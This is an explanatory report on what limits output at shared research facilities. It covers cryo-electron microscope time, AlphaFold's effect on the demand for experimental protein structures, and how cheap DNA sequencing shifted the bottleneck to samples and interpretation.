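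The plan was to give users about 200 days a year on each top microscope. According to *Electron Bio-Imaging Centre (eBIC)*, the first microscope provided 222 days in its first year, to July 2016, over 95 visits by 53 investigators. Each visit lasted 48 or 72 hours. Loading, screening and set-up took the first 4 to 8 hours, or 6% to 17% of the visit.

The largest users were groups in Cambridge, London and Oxford, where the method was already strong. The American centres make more effort to recruit newcomers. The Pacific Northwest centre, for example, offers supervised sample preparation to laboratories with few resources or in states that receive little NIH money (Wheeler, *PNCC Screening Access Mechanism*, 2026). The ESRF, the synchrotron in Grenoble, has asked applicants for a working freezing protocol and some earlier images. *From solution to structure* notes that this keeps the top microscope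 busy with good samples but shuts out groups that have no smaller microscope to prepare them on.

### Faster data collection

The ESRF's microscope now takes 700 to 800 images an hour, according to *An unattended image-processing pipeline for on-the-fly quality assessment and 3D exploration*. That is about 36,000 images in a 48-hour session. Each session can include up to four samples, or two data sets a day.

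Part of this speed comes from faster detectors, and more comes from less waiting between images. Moving the grid makes it vibrate, so modern software keeps it still and shifts the electron beam from one hole in the film's support to the next. At Montana State University, Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues cover 25 holes this way (*A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility*, 2026). By default, their software paused for one second per thousandth of a millimetre of beam shift, or 7 seconds for the farthest holes. They shortened the pauses without noticing any loss of quality, and with automated screening they often approach 500 images an hour.

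AI now automates some of the choices that operators used to make. At Duke, software recognises and colour-codes the squares of the grid, and other tools skip holes where the ice looks unsuitable. Researchers there usually screen grids in the morning and set up an overnight run in the afternoon. Particle-finding programs, some of which use neural networks, then find the molecules in the noisy images. The ESRF's standard pipeline processes images automatically while the microscope is running, so a team can switch to another grid if the first results are poor.

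The number of visits has changed much less than the number of images. The ESRF's microscope handles about 100 experiments a year, compared with 95 visits in eBIC's first year with an older generation of detector. The comparison is rough because the two facilities differ, but teams seem to use the extra speed mainly to take more images and examine more samples per visit.

### Cheaper microscopes

Most top microscopes accelerate electrons to 300,000 electronvolts (300 keV). At 100 keV, the electrons give more signal for the same damage to the protein, and the equipment can be simpler. Until recently, the main obstacle was the lack of a good detector for that energy.

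In *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV* (2023), McMullan, Naydenova and colleagues describe a prototype they built in Cambridge with a new electron source, a modified lens and a more sensitive detector. They determined eleven structures at 2.6 to 4.5 Å, each from one day of data. A 300 keV microscope still gave 10–25% better resolution from comparable images. They say that such a microscope could be an order of magnitude cheaper than current models. One tenth of Sorzano and Carazo's figure of €7.5 million would be about €0.75 million, but the claim is about a prototype and is not a manufacturer's price.

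Duke's microscope is a commercial 100 keV model, the Tundra. It does well on some proteins but less well on others, such as an HIV surface protein without an antibody attached, for which it reached only 6.7 Å while a 300 keV microscope reached 4.0 Å with the same sample. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* describes another option, which is to add a new detector to an ordinary 120 keV microscope of the kind many laboratories already own.

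| Microscope | Electron energy | Resolution reported |
|---|---|---|
| Montana State's Talos Arctica | 200 keV | usually better than 3 Å for particles above 100 kDa (about 900 amino acids) |
| Ordinary microscope with a new detector | 120 keV | 2.65–4.4 Å |
| Cambridge prototype | 100 keV | 2.6–4.5 Å |
| Duke's Tundra, better samples | 100 keV | 3.7–4.6 Å |

The table shows that many projects no longer need the most expensive microscopes, which leaves more time on those machines for the projects that do. The table can't be used to rank the microscopes, because the samples differ.

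### Which step limits most projects

Sample preparation now appears to limit most projects. McMullan and colleagues call the quality of the specimen "the most limiting factor in modern cryoEM". *CryoEM grid preparation*, a 2024 review, compares sample preparation to growing crystals, the step that held back X-ray studies of proteins for decades. According to the review, teams often compensate for a poor grid by collecting far more images, which uses more microscope time.

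Records from facilities support these specialists' judgements. *EMinsight* reports that most data sets at eBIC have a less than ideal number of particles in each image. At the University of Manchester, around half of new membrane protein projects start with an unsuitable buffer or detergent, the chemicals that keep a protein stable in solution (*Coming Clean and Avoiding Bubble Trouble*). Membrane proteins are harder to work with than most.

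A good sample can need very little imaging. Each of the Cambridge data sets held about as much data as 20 to 30 images from a modern large detector, which the ESRF's microscope would collect in roughly two minutes. The proteins were favourable cases, though, because ten of the eleven consist of several identical parts, so each particle supplied several copies of the same structure.

To illustrate the effect on output with invented figures, suppose a project takes 100 working days: 70 to prepare the protein, 20 to find good grid conditions on a smaller microscope, 2 on the top microscope and 8 for computing. Twenty teams share the top microscope, which is available 208 days a year. Each team works 220 days a year, on one project at a time.

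| Change | Days per project | Projects the teams could complete per year | Days needed on the top microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 | 88 |
| Top microscope twice as fast | 99 | 44 | 44 |
| Protein and grid work twice as fast | 55 | 80 | 160 |
| Everything except the top microscope ten times as fast | 11.8 | 373 | 746 |

Doubling the speed of the microscope raises output by only 1%, because it saves one day in a hundred, while doubling the speed of preparation raises output by 82%. A faster microscope would help more if the teams were waiting to use one, but in this example the microscope is idle for more than half of its available days.

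In the last row, the microscope becomes the limit. It could complete only 104 of the 373 projects a year, so the teams would need four microscopes to do them all. Reaching this point would take robots, or much better predictions of which protein versions and freezing conditions will work. AI that only wrote code and analysed images would not be enough, because computing takes just 8 of the 100 days. The three additional microscopes would cost about €36 million over ten years, and the teams could probably have them running within a few years.

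Cheaper microscopes can also speed up sample preparation. With the Cambridge prototype, a researcher can freeze a sample, look at it and try again several times in one morning, and the microscope is ready for a new specimen in about 15 minutes. A team that has to ship its grids to a national centre may wait days or weeks to learn that the ice was too thick.

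## What AlphaFold did to the demand for measured structures

The pessimists' second premise is that producing more results takes proportionally more facility time. Structural biology offers the closest thing to a test. Until 2021, a biologist who wanted to know a protein's shape often had to measure it at a synchrotron or with a cryo-electron microscope. In July of that year, the AI company Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, along with about 365,000 predictions that anyone could download. A year later, the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. If predictions could replace measurements, experimenters should have started to measure fewer structures.

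### How far to trust a prediction

AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. When two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network turns many such clues into a three-dimensional structure. Proteins with few known relatives provide fewer clues, so predictions for them are less reliable.

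Since 1994, the CASP contest has asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its main score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

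AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 90, the predicted positions of both the backbone and the side chains should be reliable. Between 70 and 90, only the backbone prediction should be reliable. Scores below 50 usually mark stretches with no fixed shape.

Even the parts of a structure that AlphaFold predicts with very high confidence can be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystallographic data and with finished experimental structures. In about 100 such comparisons, as Hill and Stein summarise them, roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. If ten amino acids line the pocket where a drug binds, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Errors probably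 cluster, which would raise that figure, but a drug designer would still want to check. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the study, calls the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experimental confirmation.

### What the training data cost

Google DeepMind could train AlphaFold only because experimenters had deposited their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. The archive held 13 structures in 1976 and 13,583 in 2000 (RCSB PDB, *PDB Statistics*). Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, say the training set contained about 170,000 structures released before 30 April 2018, which looks too high for that date. The archive held about 234,000 structures in March 2025. If it grew 10% a year, as Hill and Stein report, it held about 120,000 in April 2018.

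A structure typically costs $100,000 or more to determine. At $100,000 each, the structures in the training set cost $12–17 billion. But many deposits repeat an earlier structure with small changes, and these cost less. Hill and Stein removed 27% of the archive as near-duplicates, and the same cut would lower the range to $9–12 billion, about the price of the Webb telescope. $10 billion spread over 200 million predictions is $50 each. The predictions cost users almost nothing because governments and companies had already paid for the measurements.

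### Experiments after 2021

Researchers deposited measured structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 deposits between January 2017 and March 2024, or about 8,500 a year, excluding near-duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. For more than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period, researchers had collected the data after AlphaFold's release, so they were not merely finishing old projects.

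X-ray crystallography supplied nearly three quarters of these structures, or about 6,400 a year, and cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) supplied 22%, or about 1,900. Cryo-EM was growing fast long before AlphaFold. RCSB PDB lists 57 cryo-EM structures released in 2010 and 412 in 2016. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 2021 would therefore credit AlphaFold with growth that had already begun.

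Deposits also measure how much experimenters did, not how much facility time they wanted. If a facility is turning applicants away, requests can fall for a while before any instrument sits idle. In 2023, structural biologists requested 1.2 times the shifts they received at the ESRF, so they could have requested 17% fewer and still filled the same shifts. The steady deposits rule out a collapse in demand but not a modest fall.

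Two more research teams have tried to isolate AlphaFold's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used 5 million publications, patents and protein structures to follow researchers who built on AlphaFold. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, measured how often experimenters chose unfamiliar proteins.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Funder |
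|---|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers building on AlphaFold, against other structural biologists | 45–49% higher rate of structure submissions | Google DeepMind |
| Hill and Stein | All deposits, before and after July 2021 | Almost no change | None named in the acknowledgements |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, against those it predicts poorly | 41% more deposits for fully predicted proteins | SSHRC, a Canadian public research council |
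| Sun and colleagues | Share of new projects on novel proteins, against the earlier trend | A long decline stopped | None named in the acknowledgements |

The first result is the most favorable to AlphaFold and the weakest evidence of its effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work for the Innovation Growth Lab, which acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the analysis independent and says the increase was in "novel" structures, although the 45–49% covers submissions of all kinds.

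The larger problem is that researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with similar non-users but accept that they cannot establish cause and effect. Hill and Stein cite the economist Yu's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the program. The flat total also suggests that AlphaFold did not cause the whole difference between users and non-users. If it had raised a fast-growing group's output by nearly half, the total should have risen noticeably, unless everyone else deposited less.

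The 41% in Mohnen and Gans is easier to reconcile with a flat total because it is a relative figure. Suppose experimenters deposit 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones. If they move 17 from the second group to the first, the ratio becomes 117 to 83, a relative gain of 41% with no change in the total. Such a shift should have raised the average confidence score of the proteins experimenters chose, but Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point. The two papers cover different periods and use different statistical controls, and nobody has resolved the conflict. Neither paper supports the idea that predictions caused a large drop in experiments.

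Researchers also disagree about how AlphaFold affected the study of unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues report that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and then levelled off. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend, and the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures of unsolved proteins, and fewer structures from entirely new families.

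Differing definitions may explain part of the conflict. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, while Mohnen and Gans use a 50% threshold. A protein that shares 60% with a solved one can therefore count as new in the first study and familiar in the second. AlphaFold may have drawn experimenters to moderately unfamiliar proteins but not to the strangest ones.

### Predictions instead of experiments

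Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Austria wanted to know how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. It had already found Bouncer, an essential protein on the egg. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose structure nobody had measured. The team used this prediction, rather than waiting for a measured structure, to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. It tested the idea with laboratory experiments and published it in 2024.

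Hill and Stein looked for the same effect across about 547,000 well-documented proteins, of which 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for those proteins, so they served as the comparison group. From 2022 to 2024, the number of papers on the other proteins, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 16–25% relative to the comparison group. By 2024 the difference had reached 35–40%. Some of it may reflect researchers moving away from familiar proteins rather than doing more work in total.

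Most of these predictions were for proteins that no one was about to measure. At 8,500 structures a year, experimenters would have needed about 59 years to solve the other 503,000 proteins, even if they never measured the same one twice. Predictions mainly met needs for which no one had requested facility time, which helps explain why biologists could get so many more structures without giving up much beam time.

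The gain has not yet reached drug development. Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of drug-like molecules on the previously unsolved proteins, although the estimate is noisy and companies keep many tests secret. A drug developer must also know what a protein does in the body and whether blocking it would help a patient. Answering those questions requires cell and animal experiments, which became the next bottleneck once structures were easy to obtain.

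### Predictions that make experiments easier

In X-ray crystallography, researchers work out the density of electrons at each point **r** in a crystal from the waves that the crystal scatters:

ρ(**r**) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos(2π**h**·**r** − φ).

Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The sum runs over all the waves, each with a label **h**, a strength |F| and a phase φ. A detector records the strengths but not the phases, and both are needed to calculate the structure.

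The usual solution, molecular replacement, calculates approximate phases from a similar, already solved structure. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence. Teams without a similar enough structure often needed extra measurements, for instance on crystals with heavy atoms added. An AlphaFold prediction can now serve as the starting structure.

*AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review from Google DeepMind, describes cases where this worked after every starting structure from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Another tool automatically repeats the process, using the prediction to interpret the measurements and then using the measurements to improve the prediction (*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*).

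Hill and Stein split X-ray structures in the archive into five groups of roughly equal size, according to how closely each protein resembled one already solved. After AlphaFold, the share that used molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%, among structures with no similar solved protein. It rose by 12 points among those with distant relatives and by 5 to 7 points in the other groups. The average rise is about 10 points, or around 640 structures a year. By early 2024, among teams that used the method without a close solved relative and named their starting structure, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

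All of these teams still needed a synchrotron, because they had to grow a crystal and put it in a beam. The prediction saved them analysis and sometimes extra measurements, so it made their beam time more valuable, contrary to the pessimists' third premise.

### Predictions that lead to more experiments

Proteins often change shape as they work, and they bind to drugs or other molecules. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape for one chain. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) review its limitations and report that it often predicts alternative shapes inaccurately or misses them. A biologist who already has the main shape may therefore use facility time to study the others.

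In Mohnen and Gans's account, a prediction makes an experiment more attractive by lowering its cost and less attractive by revealing part of the answer in advance. The prediction reveals most of what a protein's first measured structure would show, but for the same protein with a drug attached, it lowers the cost and leaves the main question open. Their results fit this account. Among well-predicted proteins that already had a measured structure, further deposits rose by 64%, with an especially strong increase for new shapes and for structures with other molecules attached.

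Such demand can multiply in drug research. One protein may have hundreds of candidate drugs, and a team may want to see how each of them binds. A single prediction can speed up the analysis of every structure in the series, but each combination of protein and drug needs its own measurement. Faster analysis then makes a longer series worthwhile.

The mix of instruments also seems to be changing. For well-predicted proteins, Mohnen and Gans find a significant rise in cryo-EM structures and no clear change in X-ray ones. Sun and colleagues report that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 39% of new cryo-EM structures and 20% of new X-ray structures. If requests for facility time follow the same pattern, AlphaFold is increasing demand for microscopes more than for synchrotrons, which is fortunate because microscopes are much quicker to add.

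Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may keep using their hard-won skills to measure structures even where predictions would do. But leading journals have published measured structures at about the same rate since 2021, so other scientists still seem to value them.

### Later models

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It could replace some of the experiments that its predecessor encouraged. Optibrium, which sells drug-design software, warns in Drug Discovery World (2026) that such models can perform worse on targets unlike their training data. The company has an interest in pointing out the limits of free alternatives.

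ISTA, a research institute in Austria, and its partners have developed a way to guide AlphaFold with experimental data. Each prediction made this way uses measurements as an input, so better software may increase the demand for them.

Better models will also need new kinds of training data. Mohnen and Gans worry that laboratories have too little reason to measure the most unusual proteins. If such a structure adds τ to the value of later models and the laboratory receives only a share θ of that, the laboratory undervalues the experiment by (1 − θ)τ. A facility could correct for this by reserving some time for proteins from unexplored families.

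The American Protein Structure Initiative tried something similar from 2000 to 2017, choosing targets from families without a known structure. Fewer than 3% of its targets led to a deposited structure, and each deposited structure cost about $66,000–138,000. AlphaFold might improve that success rate today, but its predictions are often least certain for the proteins such a programme would choose.

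### Fields without such an archive

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck problem that is clearly defined and has enough existing data. Protein folding met both conditions unusually well. Journals had required researchers to deposit their structures in one public archive, and CASP gave everyone the same blind test. There were also evolutionary clues in the sequences of millions of proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

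Few users of shared facilities have anything similar. At a synchrotron, a team studying polluted soil and a team studying a battery may use the same beamline but record different quantities under different conditions, so their results cannot be combined into one training set. Telescope archives are larger and more uniform. A model trained on them can classify supernovae, as the Dark Energy Survey showed, but it cannot determine from data on other stars whether a particular star has a planet.

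Particle physics also differs because physicists already have a theory that predicts most collisions well, and they run the collider largely to find where that theory fails. A model that reproduced past collisions perfectly would not show what happens at an energy nobody has reached.

Other fields could build an archive on purpose, as NSLS-II has begun to do by giving beam time to groups that produce training data. With automation, a single station could measure 120,000 samples in three and a half years, at ten minutes a sample and about 5,900 hours of beam a year. Preparing that many samples would probably take much longer, and researchers would first have to agree on what to measure and how to record it.

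## How falling costs changed sequencing centres

AlphaFold depends on DNA sequences from a vast number of species, which biologists could collect only because reading DNA had become cheap. In the 1990s, sequencing was slow and expensive, and a few large centres did most of it. Twenty universities and research centres in six countries shared the work of the Human Genome Project, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The project, which Congress began funding in 1990, cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices and finished more than two years before its 2005 target, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ*.

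By June 2000, the centres together were reading about 1,000 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) every second. A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so one pass took five weeks, and an accurate sequence needs many passes.

### Reading millions of fragments at once

The project's machines passed each DNA fragment through a thin glass tube, with about a hundred tubes in a machine. From 2005, companies sold machines that read millions of fragments side by side. The most common kind works like this:

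1. A technician breaks the DNA into pieces a few hundred bases long and loads them onto a glass surface, where they stick.
2. The machine copies each piece on the spot until it forms a cluster bright enough for a camera to see.
3. It washes dyed bases over the surface. Every cluster takes up one base, and the dye shows which.
4. The camera photographs the surface, the machine removes the dye, and the cycle repeats about 150 times.
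5. Software works out where each short read belongs by comparing it with a known genome.

Each wash of reagents extends the DNA in every cluster by one base, whether the surface holds a million clusters or ten billion. Sequencer makers can therefore raise output by packing clusters closer together, with little extra time or reagent.

The method needs a great many reads. If N reads of length L land at random on a genome of length G, the average number of reads over each base, called the coverage, is

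c = NL / G,

and about e^(−c) of the genome gets no read at all. A coverage of 5 would miss 0.7% of a human genome, or 21 million bases. Laboratories usually aim for 30, because they also need several reads of each base to tell an error from a real difference. That takes about 620 million reads of 150 bases.

NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds since 2001, when it was about $95 million. The cost had fallen to about $7 million by late 2007, while the centres were still using the older method. They then switched to parallel machines, and the cost fell from about $3 million to $750,000 during 2008. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, gives a cost of about $500 for 2022.

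That is a 190,000-fold fall, or a halving every 14 months. If the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years, it would have risen about 1,300-fold over the same period (DataHub's figure of 100-fold is too low). The series is not adjusted for inflation (Our World in Data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, 2025), so the real fall was larger.

### Advertised price and full cost

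NHGRI's figures include staff, machines and overheads, but leave out most of the later analysis. Manufacturers' advertised prices usually cover only the chemicals and disposable parts. The prices below come from sandiegomics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*, Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* and BriefGlance's *Illumina Launches TruPath Genome to Enhance Rare Disease Diagnostics* (2026).

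| Maker and product | Advertised price per human genome |
|---|---|
| Ultima | $80 |
| Element, VITARI | $100 |
| Illumina, NovaSeq X | $200 |
| Oxford Nanopore, PromethION Plus | about $345 (target) |
| Illumina, TruPath | $395, including analysis |

The two most expensive products give more information about regions that short reads cover badly. Even the cheaper ones may differ in quality. Illumina found its NovaSeq X more accurate than an earlier Ultima machine, but it has a commercial interest in that result.

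Element's machine costs $689,000. Suppose a laboratory spreads that over five years and employs one technician at $100,000 a year (both assumptions are invented):

| Cost per genome | 500 genomes a year | 5,000 genomes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and disposable parts | $100 | $100 |
| Machine | $276 | $28 |
| Technician | $200 | $20 |
| Total | $576 | $148 |

Both totals exclude sample preparation, data storage and analysis. A "$100 genome" is realistic only for someone who keeps the machine busy, so a laboratory with a few dozen samples does better to send them elsewhere for sequencing.

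Most laboratories can now buy a machine, or send their DNA to a company or a university's shared laboratory and pay for the data. No committee has to rank the request. Ultima Genomics claims that a single UG200 Ultra, one of the largest machines, can sequence more than 60,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage. That would be about 180 million bases a second, or 180,000 times the combined rate of the Human Genome Project's centres in 2000.

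### Why the Joint Genome Institute still turns people away

The Joint Genome Institute (JGI) in Berkeley, California, opened in 1997 to work on the human genome. Now a user facility funded by the US Department of Energy, it sequences plants, fungi and microbes free of charge for researchers who win a place. The 2019 figures below come from Berkeley Lab, which hosts JGI, and the 2023 figures come from NERSC (2024), the supercomputing centre that works with JGI.

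| Call | Full proposals | Approved | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main annual call for 2019 | 84 | 23 | 27% |
| Joint call with a chemistry facility for 2019 | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| All proposals in 2023 | 161 | 64 | 40% |

The higher rate in 2023 doesn't show that competition eased, because that row may include smaller calls. Proposal counts also don't measure the size of each proposal. JGI caps the data each team can request, and the usual cap rose from 2.5 trillion bases in the 2019 call to 10 trillion in JGI's *CSP FY2026 Call* (2025).

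JGI's applicants want more than sequencing. Tanja Woyke, who runs its user programmes, says in *Genome Insider S3 Episode 5* that a request for 20 microbial genomes is too small. JGI looks for projects that have hundreds or thousands of samples, or that combine sequencing with other work, such as making DNA to order or measuring the chemicals an organism produces.

Review takes about a month. A successful team then has three years to send its samples, and most projects last one to two years. In 2009, JGI warned users that approved projects could queue for weeks or months before sequencing began. Some project time now goes on making DNA, which takes about 90 days for a gene under 5,000 bases and longer for bigger pieces.

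Reading DNA also appears to be no longer JGI's main expense. In 2023 JGI read 717 trillion bases and received $89.4 million. At Illumina's advertised price for human genomes, the chemicals for that much sequence would cost about $1.5 million, less than 2% of the budget. The true share is surely higher, because long reads and small samples cost more, but even ten times that amount would be only 17% of the budget.

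In the same year, JGI made 11 million bases of new DNA, or one for every 65 million it read. Researchers use this DNA to test what genes do, for instance by putting it into a microbe. JGI doesn't need to make as much DNA as it reads, because it reads each base many times and most genes don't need a test. But in its call for 2026, JGI acknowledges that scientists can generate sequences far faster than they can establish what the genes do.

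### What became scarce instead

As sequencing becomes cheaper, the other steps in a genome study make up more of the total cost. Suppose recruiting a volunteer and obtaining their health records costs $1,000, and interpreting the genome costs another $1,000 (both figures are invented). Sequencing would account for 99.7% of the total at its 2008 price of $750,000, but 9% at $200. Another tenfold fall from $200 would reduce the total by only 8%.

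Between 2006 and 2010, the British health study UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69, who gave blood and agreed to let researchers follow their health. The study kept their samples frozen until sequencing became affordable, and released almost all of the genomes in November 2023. Sequencing them cost about £200 million, or £400 each. Researchers could then generally use family doctors' records for fewer than half of the volunteers. Sequencing would cost less today, but anyone repeating the study would still have to recruit half a million people and wait for some of them to fall ill.

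The number of volunteers limits what even a perfect analysis can find. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people carries a certain genetic variant, and 1 in 100 people develops a certain disease within ten years. Among UK Biobank's roughly 500 carriers, about 5 would develop the disease even if the variant had no effect, and about 10 would if it doubled the risk. By the rule physicists use at the LHC, the significance is roughly 5/√5, or 2.2 standard deviations, which is too weak for a search through 20,000 genes. Reaching 5 standard deviations would take five times as many carriers, or about 2.5 million volunteers.

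AI can partly overcome this limit. If it correctly identified five equally common variants that damage the same gene in the same way, researchers could count their carriers together, and the existing 500,000 volunteers would be enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, makes predictions of this kind. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter changes that swap one amino acid for another as probably harmful or probably harmless, while human experts had classified about 0.1%.

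AI labour can therefore do more to relieve the shortage of interpretation than any other shortage. Berkeley Lab's *AI is data hungry* (2025) describes JGI as becoming an "AI-centric user facility". JGI uses an AI model called GenomeOcean to read and write DNA, and Zhong Wang, a scientist there, said that "we are drowning in data, but we are starved for knowledge" (MeriTalk's *GenomeOcean* (2026)).

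AI can help less with health records. It can extract diagnoses from doctors' notes, but patients and health services decide who may see those notes. It can't supply blood samples or soil from a remote desert. JGI's reviewers check that applicants have the money, permits and skills to collect the samples they propose, and the expertise to analyse the results, because JGI doesn't want the data to sit unused.

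AI can choose the most informative variants to test in the laboratory and design the experiments, and robots can run many experiments at once. But the cells still need time to grow, and a test in a dish may not show what a variant does in a person over forty years.

### Why telescopes and colliders have not become cheap in the same way

One explanation is that sequencers are small machines that companies can build repeatedly and sell to thousands of customers, whereas a giant telescope has one customer and its builders may never make another. Sequencer customers also keep buying chemicals, which gives makers a steady income to spend on the next model, and each model can correct the faults of the last. Ultima Genomics launched its UG 100 in 2024 and says that its successor, launched in 2026, has twice the output per run.

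Most of the fall in sequencing costs came from reading more fragments on each surface. Repeated production alone cannot account for it. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by something like 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, making a thousand units, or ten doublings, would cut the cost by about 89%. A 190,000-fold fall would take 54 doublings, which would require more machines than anyone could ever build.

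Sequencing prices fell much more slowly in the decade after 2015, even though sequencers were still small, sold commercially and replaced by new models every few years. Those features alone therefore don't explain the faster fall before 2015. According to Illumina (2025), a genome cost around $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025. The price halved about every 14 months in the first five years and about every four years in the next ten.

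Weak competition is a plausible reason, since Illumina dominated the market for most of that decade. The top cryo-electron microscopes, which also come from very few makers, still cost millions of euros. The $80 and $100 prices from Illumina's rivals also fit this explanation. But Illumina had introduced its $200 genome before Ultima's first machine went on sale, so either the threat of competition was enough or the easiest technical improvements had already been made. The evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

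Telescopes and colliders also face physical limits that even a competitive market with thousands of buyers would not remove. Sequencer makers could shrink the clusters on a machine's surface because DNA fragments are tiny and chemists can copy them. Astronomers cannot copy the light of a faint galaxy before it arrives, so they need a large mirror to collect it. A proton collider needs a larger ring or stronger magnets to reach higher energies.

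Some parts of these machines can still improve as sequencers did. ESO's 4MOST, for example, works on a 4-metre telescope that opened in 2009. It takes the spectra of many stars at once, so it wastes much less of their light than an instrument that takes one spectrum at a time, although it collects no more light from each star.
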